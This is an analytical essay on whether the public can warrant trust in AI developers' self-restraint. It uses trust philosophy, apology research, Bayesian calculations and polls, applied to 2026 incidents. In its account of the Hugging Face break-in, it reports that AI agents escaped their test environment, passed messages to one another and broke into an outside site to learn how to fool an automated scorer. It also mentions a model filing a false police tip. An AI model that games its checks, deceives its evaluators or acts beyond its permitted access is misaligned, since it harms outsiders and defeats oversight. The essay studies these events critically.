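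The vaccine case has a similar gap, though Irzik and Kurtulmus admit they are guessing at people's values. Scientists had to consider the whole population and the cost of treating more cases of measles. Parents thought mainly about their own child, whom other people's vaccinations would partly protect. Wrongly concluding that the vaccine was unsafe was therefore a worse mistake by the scientists' values than by the parents'. Irzik and Kurtulmus think well-informed parents could reasonably have withheld enhanced trust, with neither side at fault. Basic trust still gave those parents good reason to believe the vaccine was safe.

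The gap probably runs in a more worrying direction with AI developers. In the vaccine case, the experts were the ones counting harm to other people. Needless delays hurt the developer itself, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Values can also enter through a test's design, where they are harder to notice. Wilholt discusses a proposal that every study of environmental harm from genetically modified crops should start from a hypothesis about how the harm would occur. This would produce fewer false alarms, but scientists would miss harms that nobody had thought of. A developer that tests only for dangers on its own list makes the same trade-off. OpenAI's July tests measured hacking skill, but the trouble came from agents leaving the test.

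### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

Most people cannot check whether a safety test was any good, so they need another way to find good reasons for trust. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that they can assess the experts instead. She proposes judging experts on their expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which is largely a matter of how they respond to criticism, and then looking for a consensus among those who pass.

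Anderson ranks expertise from no training up to leadership in the relevant field. A doctorate in an unrelated science counts for little. Warning signs of dishonesty include a conflict of interest, earlier misconduct and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. An irresponsible expert avoids peer review, refuses to share data without good reason or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution insists that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that lead from four-legged land animals to whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

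Anderson thinks that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the internet can easily apply these criteria to global warming, her main example. She is probably right about that case, in which scientific academies have published plain statements of the consensus. The criteria are much harder to apply to a new controversy. Someone without research training may not know where to find a review of the literature, or how many dissenters it takes to rule out a consensus. Anderson advises suspending judgement until a consensus forms, but that is little help to a company that has to decide this week whether to give an AI agent access to its files.

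AI developers do well on expertise, since they employ many of the leading researchers. Honesty is harder to establish, because a developer's safety staff work for the company that profits if their findings are reassuring. This does not show that the staff are dishonest, but Anderson counts such a conflict as a reason for caution, and so does the public, according to the surveys that Irzik and Kurtulmus cite. The record on responsiveness is mixed. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research fuller data after they noticed gaps, but according to Congressman Pat Ryan, it refused to tell him whether it knew of other incidents.

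That refusal would also count against the company under a criterion that Avitabile and Demichelis (2024), in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, want to add to Irzik and Kurtulmus's list. They think experts should not hamper public discussion of a subject when public interests are at stake. An expert who answers questions helps lay people judge the claim and gives them evidence about the expert.

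Consensus, the main criterion for trusting experts on global warming, is often missing for AI models. Thousands of scientists in many countries can study the climate, but only the developer's staff and the people they choose to give access can study a model before its release. The public may therefore hear one expert opinion and have no independent ones to compare it with.

The staff's qualifications are also a limited guide to how the organisation behaves. Wilholt argues that a research group's trustworthiness depends on its social organisation, including how information moves between its members, and that outsiders often cannot see this. The qualifications of OpenAI's staff, for example, could not have shown anyone that news of the agents' message board would not reach the company's leaders.

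### When distrust is reasonable

Even when an expert is trustworthy, some people may need more evidence than others before they have good reason to trust her. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. They misled the men about their condition and withheld treatment. Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that, given this history, African Americans may be justified in demanding more evidence of a medical scientist's honesty and goodwill than other people do.

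Heidi Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, argues that members of a marginalised community suffer an injustice when they lose the benefit of useful scientific knowledge because researchers work in isolation from them and society does not provide the conditions in which they could responsibly trust the results. She cites a report that Native Americans became wary of genetic research after the Havasupai tribe sued over the use of its members' blood samples. On this view, institutions have to change before these communities have the reasons to trust that others already have, and it would be a mistake to treat their distrust as ignorance that better publicity could cure.

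Naomi Scheman's *The Epistemic Role of Trust Between Scientists and Lay Publics* gives a ground for distrust that does not depend on past abuse. Scientists simplify the world to study it, for example by isolating a substance in a laboratory. Scheman argues that applying the results outside the laboratory takes just as much work, and that scientists usually need help from people who live with what is being studied. When scientists skip this work, public mistrust is "rationally well-founded", however good the science. The argument fits AI testing rather well, because agents may behave differently on the open internet than in an environment that a developer believes it has sealed. The moderator of the German wiki had seen something about the agents that he could not have learned from laboratory results.

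People can have good reason to distrust a claim and still be wrong about it. A patient with every reason to doubt doctors can turn down a treatment that would have saved her life, which is partly why Grasswick counts the loss of trust as a harm. The history justifies asking for more evidence, but refusing to consider any would be hard to defend.

### The dispute over transparency

Several philosophers think that transparency, an obvious way to give people better reasons to trust, can backfire. One of them, Stephen John, uses climate science in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or even honest. He argues that people with a false picture of how science works may reject well-supported conclusions when they get an accurate view of ordinary scientific disputes.

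According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. An institution that cared only about being trusted would therefore report only good news, and might have to lie to do it. The paper attributes this problem to the public's image of science as infallible, and recommends better education about how science works so that people no longer see every admitted error as a scandal.

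Critics object that John's view is paternalistic. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that the patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people, and that this deserves as much attention as lay people's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting lies that sustain public trust in science, and rejects that view. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, argues that experts owe the public transparency whether or not it raises trust.

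John's argument also depends on the institution already being reliable. If climate science is sound, people who believe its conclusions for poor reasons still end up with true beliefs. But the public is trying to find out whether AI developers are reliable. A developer that hid its failures to protect public confidence would be assuming its own reliability. In Irzik and Kurtulmus's terms, it would also break the condition of honest communication, so any trust it preserved would not be warranted.

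The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* argues that experts often act for reasons that only other experts can understand. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent reasons the public will accept, or do only what they can easily explain. Nguyen grants that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but thinks it also harms expertise. For example, a safety researcher may find a test result odd and want to stop the test before she can say what is wrong. If her company has promised to publish and justify every stop, she may let the test run.

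That is a real drawback, but OpenAI's decision in June to let the hacking test run shows the opposite danger. An outsider less used to strange agent behaviour might have asked the obvious question. Nguyen's worry also applies mainly to disclosure to non-experts. A developer could explain an unusual decision to qualified outsiders and publish a simpler account for everyone else.

A more general doubt is whether checking on people is compatible with trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that someone who monitors another person beyond a certain point no longer trusts them. Grasswick cites Cynthia Townley's view that trusting someone commits us to not checking up on them. Applied strictly, this view would rule out gathering the evidence that warranted trust requires. It seems more sensible to say that people can check a party's past conduct to decide whether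 to rely on its word next time.

### From believing developers to letting them restrain themselves

All these accounts are about whether to believe what experts say. Irzık and Kurtulmus themselves distinguish this from trust in the wider consequences of what scientists do, and note that pollsters ask about the two separately. One can believe every safety report that a developer publishes and still doubt that it would cancel a profitable model. Trust in a developer's self-restraint needs a further argument, which might go like this:

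1. The developer can recognise a serious danger in time to act.
2. When it recognises one, it will stop, even at a high cost to itself.
3. Outsiders can tell whether it stops when it should.
4. Therefore, the public is warranted in trusting the developer to restrain itself.

The premises follow the pattern of basic trust. Ability and willingness would make the developer trustworthy, and outsiders' view of its conduct would give the public good reason to think it is.

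*Ability to see the danger.* Developers have a good case here, because nobody is better placed to watch a model during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the hacking test before the break-in. But somebody also has to understand the alert and tell someone with the authority to act, and OpenAI failed at this in June. Anthropic was slow to detect and report the false police tip. Developers could fix much of this with better procedures and clearer lines of responsibility. It is harder to know how they would handle a danger that set off no alerts, since the known incidents are only the ones somebody noticed. The premise that developers can see the danger is therefore partly true, and more plausible for familiar kinds of misbehaviour than for new ones.

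*Willingness to stop at a cost.* OpenAI's shutdown of its hacking tests, its later pause in training and Anthropic's cut in internet access were probably expensive. But all three came after the models had affected outsiders, when the damage to the companies' reputations from continuing might have been worse for them than stopping. A stop is stronger evidence of a developer's willingness if nobody outside yet knows that anything is wrong. OpenAI did interrupt its tests in early July, before outsiders knew of a problem, but it resumed them within about two days, and the break-in followed.

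The evidence does not show how the staff judged the danger when they made their decision on 27 June. If they saw no serious danger, they lacked the ability to recognise it, and their willingness to stop was never tested. If they saw some danger but thought it too small to justify a stop, their threshold may have been higher than the public would have accepted. Neither would amount to knowingly putting profit before safety, and the public record does not establish that OpenAI did that. The record also does not show that a developer would give up a major model for the sake of strangers, which is roughly what this premise requires.

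The weakest premise is that outsiders can tell whether a developer is governing itself well. When a team quietly decides not to run an experiment, outsiders see nothing. A developer can announce that it has stopped something, but the public also needs to know how often it saw a warning and carried on. Six announced pauses would be impressive after six serious warnings but alarming after sixty. Outsiders sometimes catch failures, as the researchers who searched old wikis did, but only when the models have left traces on someone else's system. Even then, the public may not hear for months, as happened with the German wiki.

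Ordinary people do not need to see all this themselves. Irzık and Kurtulmus propose that warranted trust can pass from one party to another. If a journalist has warranted trust in a scientist, and her readers have strong reason to believe she took proper care, their trust in the scientist is warranted too. An inspector could pass on warranted trust in a developer in the same way, which is one reason to want outside audits. But the inspector would have to see the warnings the developer decided to ignore and the tests it stopped. Until someone trustworthy can see both, the public would have no good reason to count on a developer to restrain itself, even if it did so every time.

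## What a failure shows about a developer, and what apology and disclosure can repair

Outsiders rarely see a developer decide whether to stop, so a public failure is often their best evidence of how it governs itself. What they should conclude depends on whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. In a competence failure, someone lacked the skill or knowledge for the task or took too little care over it. In an integrity failure, someone lied, hid something or put their own interest first. OpenAI's misreading of the agents' message board in June looks like a competence failure. If the company kept quiet about the German wiki to protect its reputation, that was an integrity failure, but it may instead have thought the episode too minor to mention.

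People do not weigh failures of skill and failures of honesty equally. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why, drawing on earlier work in social psychology. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, but unskilled people cannot perform brilliantly, so one success reveals more about skill than one failure does. With honesty, a failure reveals more, because dishonest people behave well when someone is watching, while most people assume that an honest person never steals. One theft is therefore enough to convince them that someone is dishonest, and years of good behaviour may not change their minds.

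This fits companies less well than individuals, because one department can hide an incident that the rest of the company would have reported. A clean safety record is also weaker evidence of competence than a single good performance in sport, since a careless developer can go a year without an accident by luck, but nobody hits a home run without some talent.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger died on 17 September 1999, aged 18, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. He had a mild form of a rare disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial could not cure him, but he had volunteered to help test the safety of a treatment for babies with the severe form. The virus that carried the new gene set off a massive immune reaction, and his organs failed.

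At first Jesse Gelsinger's death looked like a terrible result of honest research, since doctors run early trials partly to discover unknown dangers. His father, Paul, defended the doctors that autumn. Then federal investigators found that the team had treated Jesse although his ammonia level was above the limit in the trial's rules. The team had also failed to report serious side effects in earlier patients promptly, and its consent form did not mention that monkeys given a similar treatment had died. James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, had founded a company with a financial stake in gene therapy. In his essay *Jesse's Intent*, Paul Gelsinger wrote that he learned at a federal meeting in December that the treatment had not worked in any patient, although he had understood from one of the doctors that it had. He sued the next year, and the university settled. In 2005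 the university and a partner hospital paid about $1 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

The medical cause of death had not changed, but people now had reason to see the death as the result of an integrity failure. The case is still hard to judge, because some of the findings could reflect sloppy work as easily as dishonesty, and none shows that the team expected anyone to die. But most concerned something the researchers should have told a regulator or a volunteer, and people could suspect that Wilson's company gave him a motive for dishonesty. The damage also spread to other researchers, with some justification. When the National Institutes of Health asked about similar trials, it found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

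In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Because a human had caused the first collision, Cruise might have kept much of the public's sympathy. But California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging, and suspended the company's permits. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, uses Cruise as an example and warns that people tend to blame the AI first and then lose trust in other AI systems too.

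The public would likewise have to reinterpret the Hugging Face break-in if it emerged that somebody at OpenAI had understood the danger on 27 June and let the test run to keep to a schedule. No public evidence shows this, but because it remains possible, any judgement made in the first weeks, while the developer holds most of the records, should be provisional.

### How far a failure should change people's minds

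Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is careful and a 40% chance that it is careless, which makes the odds 3 to 2. In a given year, a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident and a careless one has a 30% chance. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances:

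3/2 × 10/30 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of 33%. She can treat later evidence in the same way.

| Evidence | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | New odds | Probability that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| A serious incident | 10% | 30% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The developer promptly discloses it | 80% | 40% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Outsiders find that it concealed a second incident | 10% | 40% | 1 to 4 | 20% |

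Prompt disclosure restores some of the lost confidence but not all of it, since the incident still happened. How much it restores also depends on whether the developer could have kept quiet. If the victim is about to go public, a careless developer will probably come forward too. If the chances of disclosure were 90% for a careful developer and 80% for a careless one, instead of 80% and 40%, disclosure would raise the estimate from 33% to only 36%.

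The calculation treats care and honesty as a single trait, which is a serious simplification. A developer could have careful engineers and a secretive legal department. A customer who only wants reliable software might be concerned mostly with the engineers, but someone deciding whether to let the developer regulate itself needs to know about both.

A developer that looks harder for trouble will also find and report more of it. Suppose a careful developer detects 90% of its serious incidents, a careless one detects 30%, and both report everything they detect. The chance of a self-reported incident is then 10% × 90% = 9% for the careful developer and 30% × 30% = 9% for the careless one. Since both kinds of developer are equally likely to report an incident, a report should leave the estimate at 60%.

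An incident that the developer missed would count much more heavily against it. The chance of such an incident is 1% for the careful developer and 21% for the careless one. If outsiders are equally likely to find a missed incident at either developer once it has happened, finding one should cut the estimated probability that the developer is careful from 60% to about 7%. The exact figure means little, but the large drop suggests that people should pay more attention to who found an incident than to how many a developer has reported. The six further incidents that OpenAI reported in September, for example, could reflect worse behaviour by its models, a more thorough search, or both.

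### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each would change their trust in the plant's management. Bad news affected their trust much more than good news did. Slovic suggested that this is partly because an accident is a definite event, while good management consists largely of uneventful days. He also suggested that people give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable, and that those who already distrust an organisation tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds.

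Some of this asymmetry may be rational. In the calculation above, one incident lowers the estimate from 60% to 33%. A year without an incident raises it only from 60% to 66%, because such a year is 90% likely for a careful developer and 70% likely for a careless one. It would take five such years to undo the effect of one incident. Someone who reasoned this way would look unforgiving, but she would only be allowing for the quiet years that careless developers also have.

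Only one item that Slovic expected to raise trust had a substantial effect. It described the plant setting up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant. The students responded more to outsiders' power over the managers than to the managers' own good behaviour, but they were judging an imaginary plant, so this is weak evidence for any particular reform.

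Later studies found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views, while people in the middle gave bad news extra weight. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, likewise found that people who already trusted the managers of a hazard reacted less negatively to bad news.

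Slovic's claim therefore needs narrowing. A safety failure may greatly change most people's opinions of AI developers but have little effect on committed supporters and critics. Trust that survives a scandal is also poor evidence that the company deserves it, because some of the people who still trust the company would have explained away almost anything.

### When apology works better than denial

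An apology admits fault, but it also suggests that the accused party will try not to repeat the failure. A denial gives no such assurance, but it leaves open the possibility that they are innocent. Kim and colleagues predicted that apology would work better after competence failures, because people readily believe that skills can improve, and that denial would work better after integrity failures, because people would take an admission as proof of bad character.

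They tested this with 200 business and management students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter raised a rumour from the applicant's last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income, either because she did not know the tax code or on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised not to do it again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. The videos were otherwise identical.

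In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7 from the first experiment, in which nobody knew the truth, and from the part of the second with a guilty ruling.

| Accusation and response | Integrity, guilt unknown | Likelihood of hiring, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt confirmed | Likelihood of hiring, guilt confirmed |
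|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Lack of knowledge, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When an applicant's guilt was uncertain, she was trusted far less if she admitted deliberate fraud than if she denied it, though neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of deliberate fraud lowered ratings of the applicant's integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 before she responded.

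It is troubling that, after a guilty ruling, students rated an applicant who had lied about deliberate fraud as no less honest than one who had confessed to it. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more. But students were much less willing to hire the applicant who lied (2.82, against 4.07 for the one who confessed).

The tax return was equally wrong in every version, so the difference came from the explanation. This gives a self-governing developer a strong incentive to describe a failure as technical. OpenAI's report describes several real technical failures, but readers of such an account should also look for the decisions that people made.

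Later experiments mostly support the finding about integrity failures. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, extended the test to companies. They gave 282 students in Sweden invented newspaper articles about an energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. Some students read that the investigation had proved nothing yet, while others saw a still from hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money. Even students who saw the still rated the company as more honest and more caring when it denied everything than when it apologized, and they were equally willing to trust it after either response. Fuoli and colleagues had expected apology to work better when the evidence was strong.

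*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, helps explain the mixed record. People found an organisation's apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped to repair trust, but apologising also had an effect that worked against repair. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that saying nothing was a poor response to both kinds of failure.

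None of this shows that denial makes a guilty company more trustworthy. The participants also made their judgments within minutes, and a false denial might do much more harm over a year of leaks, lawsuits and further incidents.

### Apologies for AI failures

*The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) describes the closest experiment to the events of 2026. Choi asked 532 Americans about Hexxa, an invented company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. Hexxa either denied ever using the tool to judge candidates, excused itself by saying that the results did not reflect its values, or apologised and promised a solution. On a 7-point scale, Hexxa's reputation rose from about 4.0 to 5.0 after an apology, barely changed after an excuse and fell from 4.2 to 3.8 after a denial.

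Participants knew almost nothing about Hexxa when they first rated it, so the starting scores probably reflect indifference. The results therefore don't show that a company can improve its reputation by building a sexist hiring tool and then apologizing. The apology also came with a promise to fix the problem, so it is hard to know how much the apology itself contributed. In an earlier paper by Choi, described in PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, excuses worked about as well as apologies, and denial was again the worst response.

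Hexxa used AI but did not develop advanced models. No experiment seems to have tested an apology from a developer whose own models have harmed outsiders yet. Studies of chatbot apologies are only a distant substitute. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies for errors such as bias and invented facts, and generally preferred those that explained what had gone wrong. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises research with robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. Showing that the system had improved could raise trust above its original level.

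Scientists offer another comparison, because many fear that admitting an error will ruin their reputation. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) asked members of the public to judge researchers who either did or did not criticise their own earlier work and promise to reform their methods. Self-criticism and plans for reform made the researchers seem more trustworthy and their findings more credible. This fits Kim and colleagues' results for competence failures, since a flawed study usually suggests weak methods rather than dishonesty.

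Trust in a whole field may be harder to repair. *No Replication, No Trust?* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its results had failed to replicate, and that telling them about reforms did not restore their trust. A developer might therefore gain trust by admitting a mistake even while a run of such admissions damages trust in AI developers generally. That would give each company a reason to disclose its mistakes and the industry a reason to discourage disclosure.

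### OpenAI's response to the break-in

The management scholars Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), treat apology as one small part of a longer process. They divide it into four stages:

1. **Immediate response.** The organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an inquiry and acts on any cause it already knows.
2. **Diagnosis.** It finds out promptly and openly what went wrong, including in its own management and culture.
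3. **Reform.** It makes amends where it should and corrects the causes that it found.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the reforms have worked.

Throughout, the organisation has to prevent further bad behaviour and also give people positive evidence that it deserves trust.

OpenAI's immediate response was good once it knew what had happened. It told Hugging Face the day it found the connection and the public the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

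However, OpenAI could hardly have kept the secret for long. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. A careless developer would probably have come forward too, so the calculation's 36% result fits this disclosure better than its 50% result. On 20 July OpenAI had also described a separate incident, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If no outsider was about to expose that incident, disclosing it is stronger evidence in the company's favour.

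OpenAI published its diagnosis, a 37-page technical report, on 26 August. The report included damaging facts that only OpenAI could have revealed. Its staff had let the test continue in June, and its agents had used leaked passwords to create a repository on Hugging Face as early as 26 May, in what the company believes was unrelated activity. Admissions like these are better evidence of honesty than an expression of regret, which is easy to make.

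In its report, OpenAI explains how the agents got out in much more detail than why nobody stopped them. It traces the attack step by step but, in its account of the June alert, gives no reason for the decision to let the test run. It says that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents, then admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, without specifying which. Gillespie and Dietz would want to know why nobody stopped the agents at least as much as how they got out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and she found the report less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

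### The outside assessment

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) details the investigation's findings and terms. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, took no payment, spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

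The investigators' work improved the public account. OpenAI's first statement had described models going to extreme lengths to get the solution to a test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but had identified the risk that an automated scorer would notice the cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI let the investigators publish this finding, which is more worrying than its first statement because it involves an attempt to deceive the people or systems checking the work.

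The terms still gave OpenAI a good deal of control. It chose the dates, could remove most non-public information and suggested changes to emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material and could not rule out that it had misled them.

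*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was independent in some respects. The investigators worked for other organisations, published the terms and corrected part of OpenAI's story. A reader commenting on the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong therefore went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigation fell short of independent oversight, because the investigators were there at OpenAI's invitation and OpenAI could have declined to invite them back when they needed more data.

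The narrow scope mattered more than the editing. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The public learned about the German wiki nine days after the assessment came out.

OpenAI's planned reforms match most of the problems it diagnosed. They include stricter isolation of test environments, closer monitoring of what agents do and think, changes to training, and a more centralised incident response, which could help prevent another communication failure like the one in June. But the August assessment could not evaluate any of the reforms, and none of the plan's four areas covered telling the public about incidents. OpenAI promised a framework for that only after outsiders had exposed the wiki.

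### Incidents disclosed late

The wiki is the closest real counterpart to the concealed second incident in the calculation. How much it should count against OpenAI depends on why the company kept quiet. Someone who thinks even a careful, honest company might have overlooked thousands of odd posts on a dead website should hardly change her estimate, while someone who accepts the anonymous claims that lawyers discouraged a wider investigation should lower hers a lot.

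The middle of that range seems right on the public evidence. A careful company could have judged the posts harmless in May, but it is harder to see why one would still have left them out in late August, after publishing a long account of how agents in the same months had passed messages and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI may well be right that the wiki had no connection to Hugging Face, but readers of the August report wanted to know whether OpenAI could control its agents, and the wiki was directly relevant to that.

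Anthropic's disclosure in October looks better in one respect, because the false police tip had gone into a spam folder and might have stayed there if the company had not come forward. A developer that reports something outsiders would probably have missed gives stronger evidence of honesty than one that confirms what a victim is already investigating. The evidence is still not very strong, because by October researchers and journalists were searching for this kind of trace. The two-month delay was still a competence failure.

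OpenAI's later reports in September deserve some credit too, although they came after the wiki had made it harder for the company to stay silent. Regularly reporting minor incidents when nobody is asking would be more convincing, but establishing that record would take longer than the few months that had passed.

### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, so their decisions to leave are also evidence about a developer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks of AI rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%,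 but judged current models to be low-risk. He was speaking for himself rather than the company, and his estimate does not settle whether Anthropic is acting responsibly, since someone can think the danger is high and still believe that Anthropic is handling it well.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

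Resigning is a sacrifice, which makes these warnings more credible than an anonymous complaint. But two resignations are a small sample, and the public hears less from colleagues who looked at the same evidence and stayed. A careful company might also lose a researcher who thinks nobody should build such systems. Coxon's warning covered two companies and the technology in general, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic in particular had become less careful or honest.

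Robinson's departure bears more directly on self-governance, because outsiders rely on the kind of report he was responsible for. By "broken" he could have meant that managers ignored warnings or softened findings, which would be an integrity failure, or that teams did not share information, which would be a competence failure of the sort OpenAI had already admitted. OpenAI's reply, which concerned its controls and its pace, would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about competence. It would not answer a complaint about honesty, because people would have to trust the company's honesty to believe the reply.

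## How public opinion has moved after accidents

Most Americans already doubted AI companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and later polls give little sign that the year's safety failures made those doubts much worse. This evidence is thin. Pollsters asked about AI constantly in 2026, but none seems to have asked the same question about trust in AI developers both before and after July. The closest substitutes are repeated questions about AI in general, which can miss changes in opinion of the companies.

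### Opinion before the break-in

In February 2026, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Over those two years, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

People were also cynical about the companies' motives. In a poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. But 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people must have believed both. On 18–19 June the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*,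 2026). Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 33% did not know enough to say. Anthropic's own survey had a similar result, with 15% trusting AI companies to decide how AI develops.

Advocacy groups have reported even more distrust. In November 2025, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reported that 12% of 2,257 likely voters trusted the companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety" and 70% distrusted them. A list of polls kept by the consumer group Public Citizen includes an August 2023 poll by YouGov and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Groups that campaign for regulation have an interest in such results and choose the questions, but Pew has no such interest and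 also found a majority with little confidence.

Most of the rise in general concern about AI came in a single year. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, not an accident. Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, came just before the break-in. It was the first in which a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited.

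The best-designed baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so the researchers could track changes in individuals' answers as well as in the averages. The share who expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative went from 41.9% to 39.5%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%. Neither change was statistically significant (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Nearly all the interviews took place before the public knew about the intrusion, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the interviews ended, and OpenAI did not name its own models until 21 July.

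Annenberg's survey could detect real changes in opinion. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Americans were turning against part of the AI industry in the first half of 2026, but because of its buildings. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, most opponents of a local data centre cited electricity costs and water use among their reasons.

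### Questions asked in the same words

Small changes in wording can move a poll result by ten points or more, so a fair comparison needs the same question, and preferably the same pollster and method. The questions below allow such a comparison.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | None of the 2026 incidents |
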